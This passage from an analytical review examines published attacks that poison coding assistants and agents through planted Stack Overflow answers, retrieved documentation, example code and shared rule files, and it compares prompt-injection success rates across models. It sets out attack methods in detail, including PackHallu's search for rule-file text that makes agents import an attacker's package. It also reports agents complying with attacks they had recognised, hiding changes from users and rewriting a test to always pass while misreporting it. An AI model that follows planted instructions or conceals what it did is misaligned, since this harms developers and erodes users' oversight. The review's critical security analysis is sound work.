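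Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on 35 Stack Overflow problems in Python, Java, C++ and PHP. They chose problems that the models could not solve without outside help. The flaws included reads beyond the end of an array, buffer overflows, misused variables, faulty validation and infinite loops. The attack succeeded on 77% of problems for Llama 2 7B and 80% for Mistral 7B, both general models, and on 94% for CodeLlama 7B and 86% for StarChat2 15B, which specialise in code. Overall, it succeeded in 118 of 140 attempts (84.29%). It succeeded less often on the general models partly because they sometimes answered in prose, without any code to corrupt.

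The 84.29% mostly measures how often the search found a working string. On prompts built from questions, instructions and templates that the search had not used, the strings produced the flaw 58% of the time. The figure was 32% after the first phase alone, so training on varied prompts made a large difference. Judging from the percentages, the researchers tested only the 118 strings that had already worked. Counting the other 22 cases as failures lowers the 58% to about 49%.

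The same applies to their test on ChatChat, a real open-source assistant, for which they report a 75.92% success rate. By the same arithmetic, 46 strings worked out of the 70 problems attempted on its two models, or 66%. To avoid spreading malicious material, the researchers put the answers on local web pages and let the assistant search those, so the planted answers did not have to compete with the rest of the web.

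HACKODE also needs access to the weights of the victim's model or a closely related one. Zeng and colleagues argue that many companies run open models on their own machines to protect private code, so an attacker can optimise the string on the public version. When they tested such strings on copies compressed to four bits per weight, a common way to save memory, about half still worked. They did not test closed models, and the open models in the study date from 2023 and early 2024.

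### ImportSnare: separate text for the search engine and the model

HACKODE relies on ordinary popularity and search-engine tricks to get its planted text found. *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) attacks the retrieval step directly. It targets an assistant that looks up code documentation before answering, and tries to make it import a package the attacker controls instead of a well-known library. The planted documents contain one piece of text for the retriever, the program that selects documents, and another for the model that writes the code.

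A retriever of this kind turns every question and document into a vector and picks the documents whose vectors point in the most similar direction to the question's. The attacker does not know what victims will ask, so they collect existing programming questions as stand-ins. They then search for a string $\Delta$ of up to 20 tokens that maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(E(D \oplus \Delta),\, E(q_i)\big),$$

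where $E$ produces the vectors, $D$ is the document and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ are the stand-in questions. The string looks like gibberish and can go at the end of any line of code.

The text for the model is a readable comment that recommends the fake package, for instance as safer or more stable than the original. The attacker asks several language models to write such comments, translates them into eight languages, and uses a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, to find the version that makes the package name most likely. Adding this comment changes the document's vector, so the attacker finishes with another, shorter search for the ranking string.

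Ye, Su and Qian held back a fifth of the questions for testing and counted a success only when the fake package appeared in an import statement. For a fake version of matplotlib, a popular plotting library, an average of 7.4 of the ten retrieved documents were planted. Every target model received the same retrieval results, but GPT-4o-mini imported the fake package in 67.7% of answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.8%, GPT-4o in 9.7% and GPT-4-Turbo in 3.2%.

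The abstract's claim of success rates above 50% for libraries such as matplotlib therefore describes the best combinations. Averaged over the 12 Python targets, the rates were 33% for GPT-4o-mini, 27% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-4-Turbo, so compliance did not simply rise with coding ability. Package names that suggested safety or a new version usually succeeded more often than misspellings, which the models tended to correct. But a name containing the word "malware" still got into 20–53% of answers, depending on the model, in a test of only about 15 questions.

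### How the two probabilities multiply

An attack through retrieval needs the assistant to select the planted document and the model to follow it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

*CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, September 2026) measured both. The attacker guesses a task that developers will request, takes a correct function for it, puts a chosen weakness back in, and adds a comment falsely stating that the function is safe. The researchers added 85 such functions to a store of 12,053 sound ones and tested three open models with 9 to 16 billion parameters.

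When the request matched a task the attacker had anticipated, the retriever always included the planted function among the three it passed to the model. Code Llama 13B then reproduced the weakness in 79 of 85 cases, so the attack's overall success rate was 93%. Rephrasing the requests barely changed this rate. Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B each reproduced the weakness in 68 cases, or 80%.

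Gadey and colleagues also tried 50 programming tasks that the attacker had not planned for. The retriever selected a planted function for eight of them, and six of those eight answers contained the weakness:

$$\frac{8}{50} \times \frac{6}{8} = 0.16 \times 0.75 = 0.12.$$

The success rate fell from 93% to 12%, almost entirely because the planted functions rarely reached the model. The conditional part of the formula matters because a model may be less likely to copy a document that fits the question poorly, but eight cases are too few to tell whether this happened.

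HACKODE's 75.92% estimates only how often an assistant follows the planted answer once it has been selected. If a real assistant selected that answer for one relevant question in ten, the overall rate would be 0.10 × 0.76, or about 7.6%. That might still be enough for an attacker, because one answer can reach everyone who has the same problem. At that rate, 1,000 such questions would lead to about 76 flawed programs.

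However, a model can write the same flaw without being attacked. When Gadey and colleagues replaced the planted functions with their safe originals, Code Llama still wrote the weakness in 25 of 85 cases. It did so in 79 cases with the planted functions, so the attack added 54. This is less of a problem for ImportSnare, because a model is very unlikely to import most of the made-up package names by chance.

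The amount of planted material also matters. By default, Ye, Su and Qian poisoned every relevant document that their stand-in questions retrieved, so the model often saw the same recommendation several times. In a test on DeepSeek-V3, the attack's success rate began to rise once they had poisoned about 3% of the documents on matplotlib, or 0.01% of the whole collection. They acknowledge that a real system would search a far larger collection and might add a second ranking step that weakens their string.

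### Readable instructions against optimised strings

Attacks that use readable instructions need few resources and transfer well between models. MaPP's three general prompts worked without changes on nine models from four companies, and Heibel and Lowd needed no access to any model's weights. Ye, Su and Qian chose their readable comment with the help of one small open model and used it against closed ones.

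The closest thing to a direct comparison is a test that kept the ranking method but replaced the readable recommendation with gibberish from ReMiss, an existing method for finding strings that break a model's safety training. For matplotlib, the number of planted documents among the top ten hardly changed, at 7.3 instead of 7.4, but success on GPT-4o-mini fell from 67.7% to 8.1%. The gibberish had been developed on Llama 3.2 3B, so this is mainly evidence that such strings transfer badly between models. HACKODE's strings did much better on the models they were made for.

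ImportSnare's optimised ranking string has the same weakness. The researchers built it on one retriever and tested it on three others. For a fake version of the data-analysis library pandas, success on GPT-4o-mini dropped from 36% with the original retriever to 30%, 15% and 1% with the others.

Optimisation is most useful for flaws that nobody could openly recommend. A comment can plausibly favour one package over another, or claim that an old system needs an unsafe function, but it is much harder to justify copying one number too many into a buffer. HACKODE's string can make the model produce that error while the posted code remains correct, so a reviewer who runs or scans the posted code will find nothing wrong.

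CodePoisonRAG avoids the difficulty by putting the flaw in the example itself. The attack on Code Llama succeeded 79 times out of 85 with comments falsely claiming the code was safe and 77 times without them, so the comments hardly matter here. Nothing in the document looks strange, but a reviewer or code scanner could find the vulnerability.

It is less clear which kind of text people would notice first. A recommendation for an unfamiliar package can make any reader suspicious. Ye, Su and Qian argue that nonsense is stealthier because readers won't recognise it as an attack. That may be true of a developer skimming a long document, but a highly ranked Stack Overflow answer gets more attention, and someone could well delete the odd characters while tidying it up. Neither Ye, Su and Qian nor Zeng and colleagues tested this with human readers.

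HACKODE's success rate on Mistral fell from 80% to 11% when Zeng and colleagues put their optimised strings into variable names instead of comments, because names have to follow the rules of the programming language. XOXO's renamings have to follow the same rules, but HACKODE also had to make the model produce a particular flaw.

### Retrieval attacks on current assistants

Ye, Su and Qian showed in 2025 that manipulated reference files could make the coding assistants Copilot and Cursor suggest a malicious package. They gave no success rates because large-scale tests on such products were difficult.

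*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026) demonstrates a similar result on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attacker left a comment on a GitHub issue that made the agent attribute a suggestion to the project's maintainer and propose installing the attacker's package. Claude Code asked the user for permission, but its confirmation message repeated the false claim that the maintainer had suggested the package, which makes the user's approval a weaker safeguard. The demonstration does not measure how often the attack works.

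*AutoRedClaw* (2026) gives success rates from October 2026 for a different kind of attack, in which malicious instructions planted in emails, files and web pages are used to hijack an agent during a session. The attacks succeeded in 23.3% of 30 cases on Codex and 16.7% on Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are far below MaPP's, but the two studies differ in almost every respect. MaPP's text was presented as the user's own request and asked for a few lines of code, while AutoRedClaw's instructions came from outside material and were meant to take over the agent.

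An attacker can avoid much of the uncertainty about retrieval by putting instructions where the agent always reads them, such as in the rule files that Wang and colleagues doctored.

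## PackHallu: rule files that change which package is imported

In PackHallu (Wang et al., October 2026), the attacker adds a short passage to an ordinary rule file and shares it on a code-hosting site or a rule-file marketplace. The attacker also uploads a package to a public registry such as PyPI, the main source of Python libraries. A programmer later downloads the file and asks a coding agent for a statistics function. The agent writes the function but imports the attacker's package instead of numpy.

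The attacker's package offers the same functions as the real one, so the program still works, but it also runs whatever else the attacker has put in the package. Ye, Su and Qian, whose ImportSnare attack had the same aim, assumed that a developer would copy the suggested code, see an error about a missing module and install the package by hand. A coding agent can do all of these steps without the developer.

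The attacker doesn't need to know which agent or model the victim uses, or what the victim will ask for. But they have to choose two packages in advance, because each passage names one package to replace and one to use instead.

### A chosen name instead of an invented one

Wang and colleagues call this a package hallucination attack, which is a little misleading because the model invents nothing. In ordinary package hallucination, a model makes up a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist, and nobody has chosen that name in advance. An attacker can still exploit this by finding out which names models tend to invent and registering them, which security researchers call slopsquatting.

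Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions in nearly 200,000 answers from five recent models referred to packages that didn't exist. In an earlier study by Spracklen and others, the average rate was 5.2% for commercial models from 2024 and 21.7% for open ones. The wording of the request can matter more than the model. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested small local models and found rates of 0–10% on routine programming requests and 40–73% on requests written to bait the model into inventing a package.

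A slopsquatter can only use names that the models invent. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, so registering one of those could reach customers of several companies. But the slopsquatter can't choose which real package the invented name displaces, and has to wait for somebody to ask a question that brings the name up again. Slopsquatting seems rare so far. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, at least one of them with malware.

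In PackHallu, the attacker chooses both package names, so they can target users of a particular library. The no-attack baseline is also simpler than in CodePoisonRAG, where the model often wrote the flaw even without an attack. Wang and colleagues count only tasks on which the agent imported the correct package when nobody had tampered with the rule file, so the baseline is zero by construction.

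The PackHallu paper overstates its novelty when it describes the threat as previously unexplored, since ImportSnare came a year earlier. Attacks through rule files weren't new either. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, reported that attackers could make Copilot and Cursor write malicious code by hiding instructions in shared rule files with invisible characters. PackHallu adds an automatic search for effective wording and a much larger set of measurements.

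### A channel the agent is meant to obey

An agent should treat a web page it reads as information rather than instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that follows malicious instructions hidden in a website, and classifies this as a failure in which a third party has misled the assistant. An agent that follows a rule file has not necessarily failed in this way, because programmers write these files to give the agent instructions.

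AGENTS.md is the most common format for rule files, used by more than 60,000 open-source projects according to its website. Its maintainers recommend including anything one would tell a new teammate, such as build steps, tests and coding conventions, and their sample file contains commands for installing packages. Agents will try to run the checks that the file lists. The user's explicit requests in the chat override the file, but this gives little protection against PackHallu, because people who ask for a statistics function seldom specify that it must use the genuine numpy package.

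Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, inserts its equivalent file, CLAUDE.md, as a user message directly after the system prompt. Anthropic describes the contents as instructions and rules in its documentation, but also says that Claude treats them as context rather than enforced configuration. Claude can therefore decline to follow them, and it sometimes did in Wang and colleagues' tests.

A rule that tells the agent to use one package in place of another is normal. A company may keep its own modified version of a library, or be halfway through moving from one library to another. An honest maintainer's rule could be identical to the malicious one except for the package names. This makes injection through rule files harder to defend against than injection through web answers. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would ignore an instruction in a Stack Overflow comment,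 but it would treat the rule file as instructions and obey it.

Attackers have plenty of opportunity to plant such a file. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point to a public collection of rules for the Cursor editor that had 33,100 stars and 2,800 copies on GitHub. They used rule files for mostly generic injection, adding system commands unrelated to the user's request. With automatic execution switched on, Cursor and Copilot ran these commands in 41–84% of cases, depending on the set-up. The collection's popularity shows that programmers share rule files, but not how many would download a doctored one without reading it, which Wang and colleagues didn't measure either.

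An attacker can also change a rule file already in the project. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious library that rewrote AGENTS.md during the build. Codex then added a long delay to the program and left the delay out of its summary of the changes. OpenAI concluded in August 2025 that the attack added little to the existing danger of a compromised library, and planned no changes. NVIDIA accepted this as fair because the library could already run code. That reasoning doesn't apply to PackHallu, because publishing a rule file doesn't by itself let the attacker run code.

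### Why a plain instruction isn't enough

The simplest version of the attack is one sentence telling the agent to swap the packages. It did badly in Wang and colleagues' tests, even when they repeated it several times. They give two reasons why better wording is hard to find.

One is dilution. The passage is a small part of everything the model receives, as their breakdown of one prompt in OpenHands, an open-source agent, illustrates:

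| Part of the prompt | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tools | 4,441 | 32.1% |
| Catalogue of available skills | 4,009 | 29.0% |
| The agent's operating policies | 2,602 | 18.8% |
| Worked example of tool use | 2,040 | 14.8% |
| Harmless part of the rule file | 336 | 2.4% |
| The user's task | 149 | 1.1% |
| Injected text | 139 | 1.0% |
| Everything else | 110 | 0.8% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the dilution of the injected text mostly to the length of rule files, but in this example the file is short and the injection makes up more than a quarter of it. Nearly all the dilution comes from text the agent itself adds to the prompt. The user's task is only about as long as the injection, and the agent carries it out, so an agent can clearly follow an instruction that makes up a small share of the prompt.

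The other obstacle is sparse feedback. To test one wording, the attacker has to run an agent through a whole programming task, which may take many steps, and then learns only whether the final code contains the wrong import. Most early attempts fail, and if they all score zero, the search can't rank them by how close they came to working.

### How the search works

PackHallu replaces the full agent with a cheap imitation during the search. The attacker asks a language model to act as a coding agent and to produce, in a single response, the reasoning, tool calls and code that an agent would produce over many steps. This record is the trajectory. The attacker then looks for the malicious package's name anywhere in it, and not just in the final code. For a candidate text $p$, the score is

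$$\mathrm{Score}(p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{T}'} \mathbf{1}\big[n(p,q) \geq \tau\big],$$

where $\mathcal{T}'$ is a random sample of $T$ practice tasks, $n(p,q)$ is the number of times the name appears in the trajectory for task $q$, and $\tau$ is a threshold of at least one. A candidate can earn credit because the imitation agent considered the package in its reasoning or tried to install it, even if it went back to the real one in the end.

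This measure is crude because an agent that refuses to use the package and warns the user about it by name could score the same as one that complies. But it still helps a good deal. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, agents imported the package in 84% of tasks after a normal search, and in 57% after a search that scored only the final code.

To deal with dilution, the attacker has the model that imitates the agent also critique and revise its own failed attempts. The model explains what probably makes a candidate ineffective, proposes a strategy to fix it, and writes three new versions. Because the same model plays both roles, its explanation is partly a prediction of its own behaviour. Without the critique, the success rate in the same test fell from 84% to 62%, and without the strategy step it fell to 63%.

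The search starts from one plain instruction and runs for 20 rounds. In each round, the attacker scores every new version on ten imitation tasks and keeps the five best as parents for the next round. At the end, the attacker takes the highest-scoring version from any round. With these settings, a full run scores 282 versions on 2,820 imitation tasks in total, and it took 24 to 30 hours on one or two graphics cards. In another test, five different starting instructions led to success rates between 95% and 100%, so the choice of instruction hardly matters.

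The number of practice tasks matters most. With one task per candidate instead of ten, the success rate dropped from 84% to 21.5%. A text can easily do well on one task by luck, but the attacker needs a text that works on requests they have never seen. HACKODE's search had to draw several prompts at a time for the same reason.

The finished texts are readable English, unlike HACKODE's strings, and present the substitution as a firm project policy. Wang and colleagues ran the search only for numpy and reused the result for other libraries by changing the names.

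### The test conditions

The experiments cover 13 models and eight agent frameworks, the software that builds the prompt and gives the model its tools. Six of the frameworks are open-source, and the other two are Claude Code and Cursor. The main results come from OpenHands with five open-weight models of 7 to 31 billion parameters. These agents wrote Python files from scratch for tasks in BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems that require particular libraries. Wang and colleagues used the tasks for pandas, numpy, matplotlib, scipy and seaborn. They list 981 tasks, although the reported percentages are consistent with a sample of at most about 100 per library.

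The researchers built a harmless imitation of each library, with the original name plus a short suffix, that printed a message when a program used it. They put these imitations on a local copy of the PyPI registry and did not install them beforehand, so the agent had to fetch the package as it would in a real attack. In a real attack, the malicious package would also have to stay on the public registry until somebody installed it, which the experiment doesn't test.

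Several other conditions favoured the attacker:

- Wang and colleagues switched off every confirmation step. With confirmations on, the user would at least have a chance to see an unfamiliar package name before the agent installed it.
- In the main runs, the attacker developed the text for the same framework and model that the victim used, which a real attacker might not know.
- Every trial began with the doctored rule file already in place, so the success rates leave out the chance that a programmer notices the passage or never downloads the file.

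The choice of name may have made the attack less effective. Ye, Su and Qian found that models accepted some fake names far more readily than others, and a bare suffix gives the model no reason to choose the imitation over the real package. Wang and colleagues tested only this naming convention.

### How well it worked against rival attacks

On average, the agents imported the malicious package in 79.29% of eligible tasks. In 67.68%, the finished program also ran and triggered the test message. The gap between these two rates was widest for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which imported the package in 58% of tasks but produced a working attack in only 28%. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a larger model from the same family, imported it in 94% and produced a working attack in 86%.

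Wang and colleagues compared PackHallu with five existing methods, which they adapted to the same goal. The figures below are averages over the five libraries and five models. The averages for PackHallu and the Combined Attack come from the paper, and the others are calculated from its detailed results.

| Attack | How it finds its text | Package imported | Program also ran and triggered the message |
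|---|---|---|---|
| PackHallu | Search with critique | 79.29% | 67.68% |
| TAP | Tree search by language models | 44.90% | 33.80% |
| Combined Attack | Written by hand from several known tricks | 14.99% | 11.35% |
| Repeat Attack | Repeats a plain instruction | 13.55% | 9.60% |
| GCG | Gradient search, white-box | 7.14% | 5.14% |
| ObliInjection | Gradient search, white-box | 6.23% | 3.98% |

The paper's text reports that PackHallu was 5.29 times as successful as the Combined Attack at getting the package imported. Compared with TAP, a much stronger baseline, PackHallu was about 1.8 times as successful at getting the package imported and about 2.0 times as successful when the program also had to run.

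*Tree of Attacks* (2023) introduced TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, for jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to answer requests it was trained to refuse. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a search with three models. An attacker model proposes several variations of each prompt, the target model answers them, and an evaluator scores the answers from 0 to 10. The search discards variations that drift off topic and carries only the best ones into the next round. With Wang and colleagues' settings, it can consider up to 340 candidates, slightly more than PackHallu.

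The two methods therefore have a lot in common and may differ mainly in what they look for. The original TAP stops as soon as one prompt produces one jailbreak. An attacker who shares a rule file needs text that works on many tasks, and PackHallu did worse than TAP's average when it scored each candidate on only one task.

PackHallu's lead also depends heavily on the model. It beat TAP by 94% to 35% on Qwen3-Coder-30B and by 92% to 33% on Gemma4-31B. On GLM4.7-Flash-30B it led by only 84% to 76%, and for pandas and numpy TAP produced more programs that ran and triggered the message than PackHallu did.

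Both white-box methods did very badly, even though they had access to the weights of the victim's own model. Wang and colleagues used GCG to try to make the model begin its answer with the malicious import. This target may have worked poorly because an agent usually writes a lot of other text before any code. HACKODE's gradient search did far better on assistants that answer a question directly.

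### Does attention explain the difference?

When a language model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes. Wang and colleagues used these attention weights to study why some injected texts work better than others, looking at one library, seaborn, on Qwen3-Coder-30B. For each text, they averaged the weight each token received and then summed the averages.

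| Attack | Share of attention | Package imported |
|---|---|---|
| PackHallu | 0.68% | 97.5% |
| ObliInjection | 0.33% | 0% |
| GCG | 0.32% | 22.5% |
| TAP | 0.32% | 55.0% |
| Repeat Attack | 0.26% | 17.5% |
| Combined Attack | 0.24% | 32.5% |

PackHallu's text was the most successful and received about twice as much attention as any other. Wang and colleagues attribute its success to this attention. They suggest that the optimised tokens in GCG and ObliInjection attract attention but don't amount to an instruction the model can follow.

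The second point is convincing, but it weakens the first. ObliInjection, GCG and TAP received nearly the same attention, yet their success ranged from 0% to 55%, so the meaning of the text must matter at least as much as the attention it receives. The comparison also depends on length, because a sum over tokens grows with every token added. Wang and colleagues say that the texts were similar in length, but the Combined Attack consists of a few short sentences, while PackHallu's text had 139 tokens in their example prompt. Some of PackHallu's extra attention may come from its length.

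They also looked at why some libraries were harder to replace. NumPy, the most widely used of the five, was the hardest, with a 70% success rate, even though it was the only library they had optimised the text for. Pandas was the easiest, at 86%. Across attacks, success tended to fall as a library's downloads rose, with a median correlation of −0.69. Training data presumably contains more correct uses of popular libraries, which could make it harder to stop models from importing them. Five libraries are too few to be confident about this.

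### Transfer to other models and frameworks

A real attacker has to publish one rule file for everybody, so Wang and colleagues tested the text they had developed with Qwen3-Coder-30B on 11 other models, still in OpenHands. The agents imported the malicious package in 78% of tasks on average, almost the same as when the attacker had developed the text on the victim's own model. The rate was 76% for GPT-5.5 and 98% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

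Knowing the victim's model helped mainly against weaker models. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 58% with its own text to 35% with the transferred text, while GLM4.7-Flash-30B rose from 84% to 88%.

Wang and colleagues slightly overstate the transfer result. They say that eight of 12 models exceeded 90% on at least three libraries, but their figures show seven, and one of those is the model on which they developed the text. The numpy results are also doubtful. The paper reports 24.68% for numpy on Qwen3-Coder-30B in this comparison, but 81.82% elsewhere for what appears to be the same test. If the low figure is wrong, some of the other low numpy figures may be too, including 39% for GPT-5.5 and 20% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Without numpy, the average for the 11 models is 83%.

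Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow rule files more faithfully. This explains why the smallest model resisted best, and the same pattern appeared faintly in the MaPP results. But it doesn't hold for the most capable models, since GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex imported the package less often than several open-weight models did. Greater capability therefore probably helps a model carry out the swap without determining whether it will.

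The attack's success rate also varied by framework. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, it ranged from 60% in OpenCode to 96% in Pi Coding Agent, and was largely unrelated to how well the framework performed on ordinary tasks. Frameworks differ in their system prompts and in how they arrange the rule file among the other material. The position of the passage within the file made less difference. In OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent imported the package in 83% of tasks with the passage at the beginning of the file, 74% with it in the middle and 77% with it at the end.

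Changing the kind of task reduced the attack's success rate far more than changing the model. The rate was 53% on DS-1000, a set of data-science questions from Stack Overflow, and 18.6% (eight of 43 tasks) on RefactorBench, where the agent reorganises code across several files of an existing project. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to dilution, since the project's code takes up a larger share of the prompt. A simpler possible explanation is that existing files already import the right libraries, so an agent that is only moving code around has less need to write a new import and can see the correct name. RefactorBench also involves different libraries, and the experiment can't separate these effects. The 79% rate for files written from scratch probably overstates the danger for work on existing projects, which is a common use of coding agents.

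### Cursor and Claude Code

The most realistic tests used commercial agents whose framework and model both differed from those in the attacker's set-up. In Cursor, the package appeared in 84% of tasks when Cursor chose the model automatically and in 88% with its Composer 2.5 model, and nearly all of those programs ran. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant agent in this comparison, with the package appearing in 44% of tasks. Wang and colleagues didn't test Sonnet 4.6 in any other framework, so the resistance could come from the model, Claude Code or both.

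They also read through Claude Code's complete record for 87 numpy tasks, including its reasoning, and sorted the outcomes:

| What Claude Code did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Cited the planted passage as a project requirement and complied | 22 |
| Complied without mentioning it | 2 |
| Recognised the attack in its reasoning but complied anyway | 3 |
| Wrote the malicious import, then returned to numpy when the import failed | 33 |
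| Recognised the attack and refused | 16 |
| Used numpy without mentioning the passage | 11 |

The attack succeeded in the 27 tasks in the first three rows, or 31%. In most of them, Claude Code treated the passage like any other rule and explained that it was following the project's requirements. In one of the three cases where it recognised the attack, it decided in its reasoning to tell the user about the conflict, but in its final message it left this out and told the user to install the malicious package.

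In 33 tasks, Claude Code wrote the malicious import and ran the program, which failed because the package wasn't on the machine. It then went back to numpy instead of installing the missing package. In the example that Wang and colleagues print, it identified the passage as a likely injection only after the error. Including the successful attacks, Claude Code initially accepted the substitution in 60 of 87 tasks (69%). Suspicion stopped the attack in 16 tasks, about half as many as the missing package did. If the package had already been installed, for instance by a colleague using the same rule file, those 33 imports would not have failed.

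## How current models do against off-task and near-task injection

Published injection success rates for Anthropic's models are often far below the rate at which Claude Code accepted PackHallu's swapped package, and sometimes below 1%. In many injection tests, however, the injected instructions call for something outside the user's request, such as sending money or deleting a file. Near-target injections, such as those that cause a wrong import, instead aim for an outcome close to the correct one but wrong or harmful in one respect. The published rates are reassuring about generated code only if models that resist generic injection also resist near-target injection.

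### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, to hijack agents through planted text. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

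Participants chose from 41 scenarios. They saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to make the agent take. They wrote text for one fixed place, such as a code comment or the description of a proposed change, read the agent's reply and tried again. Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But every failed draft counts as an attempt, which lowers the rates. Participants still successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

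Injection attempts succeeded 2.51% of the time in the 15 scenarios with coding agents, compared with 3.13% for agents that operate a computer screen and 4.82% for agents that use other tools. The organisers built the coding scenarios from real repositories and coding session transcripts, and they suggest that models may have seen similar material during safety training.

In most scenarios, an attack had to meet two conditions to succeed. In coding scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had run the attacker's chosen command or changed the chosen file, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply hid the manipulation. Many attacks met the first condition but failed the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply hid the manipulation in about 53% of those. For Opus 4.5, the reply hid the manipulation in 23.7% of the attempts where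 it took the harmful action. Combined with its overall success rate, this implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

The coding figure combines attacks on the agent's actions with attacks on the code. In one scenario, planted documentation told the agent a test was unreliable. The agent rewrote the test so it would always pass and told the user the change made it more stable. This comes close to targeted injection, because the attacker's chosen code ends up in the user's project. In another scenario, the attacker wanted the agent to run a destructive command. The organisers also chose harmful actions related to the agent's current work, so the competition doesn't measure off-task injection on its own.

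The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who wants one text to work on every model would therefore do best to develop it on the most resistant one available. PackHallu's text transferred well without this step, perhaps because a rule file carries more authority.

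Planting text that imitated the model's private reasoning was the most successful strategy, working in 4.3% of attempts. This fits Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's finding that models recognise their own reasoning largely by its style. Most other strategies did nearly as well, succeeding in 3–4% of attempts.

### Attacks that fit the user's task

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares two alternatives to PackHallu that generate attacks automatically, the gradient search GCG and the language-model search TAP. The tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents handle office files and email, bank payments, travel bookings and Slack messages, but no programming tasks. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and a program then checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

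When GPT-5 wrote the attacks, TAP succeeded 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and less than 5% of the time against GPT-5 itself. But GPT-5 was vulnerable on more task pairs than this low rate suggests. Across four separate searches, reusable attack texts succeeded against it at least once on 30% of the 80 task pairs.

Qwen3-4B often followed text that claimed authority and ordered it to drop the user's task, while GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders. The attacks that worked on GPT-5 looked like part of the task. Some resembled a document the agent would read for the task, such as a bill with the attacker's account number on it. Others presented the harmful action as a step required before the user's task.

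Hofer and colleagues base this contrast on reading examples and give no counts. The contrast suggests that GPT-5 had learned to recognise interruptions better than it had learned to check requests that seem to belong to the task. The wording of the injections was closer to the user's task, but the attacker still wanted an unrelated payment or deletion, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the attacker's outcome is close to what the user asked for.

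The low rates also depend on how capable the attacker is. When GPT-5-mini wrote the reusable texts instead of GPT-5, their success rate against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used a group of cooperating attack agents and similarly found that every model it tested became easier to hijack as the attacking model became more capable. A rate near zero may therefore mean only that the test used a weak attacker.

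### Developers' tests of coding agents

Developers publish some prompt injection results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes injection among the agent safety tests, and its earlier cards gave separate figures for coding.

VentureBeat, citing the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that none of 200 injection attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. According to Digital Applied (2026), the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a 0.41% success rate on coding for adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the model under test, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6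 but has the worse coding figure, so the two cards probably used different tests.

The figures comparing Opus 5 with other companies' models come from a general benchmark by Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) puts an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts at 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark (the best model from another company), and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Both sets of figures come from Anthropic, which sells Opus 5. Results also depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Opus 4.5 had a 0.5% attack success rate in the public competition. In another Gray Swan test, single "very strong" attacks against it succeeded 4.7% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 100 attempts 63% of the time,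 according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

Resistance to attacks in one setting doesn't always carry over to another. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports that none of 140 multi-step browser attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded. On a related benchmark for coding agents, hand-written attacks through skills, which are reusable instructions that an agent loads, had a maximum success rate of 100% against the same models. Saban concludes that developers have concentrated their safety training on browsers.

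Opus 4.6 shows the opposite pattern, with no failures in coding and many in a graphical interface. The channel through which the injection arrives may matter more than whether the agent is programming or browsing. Agents are meant to follow both skills and rule files.

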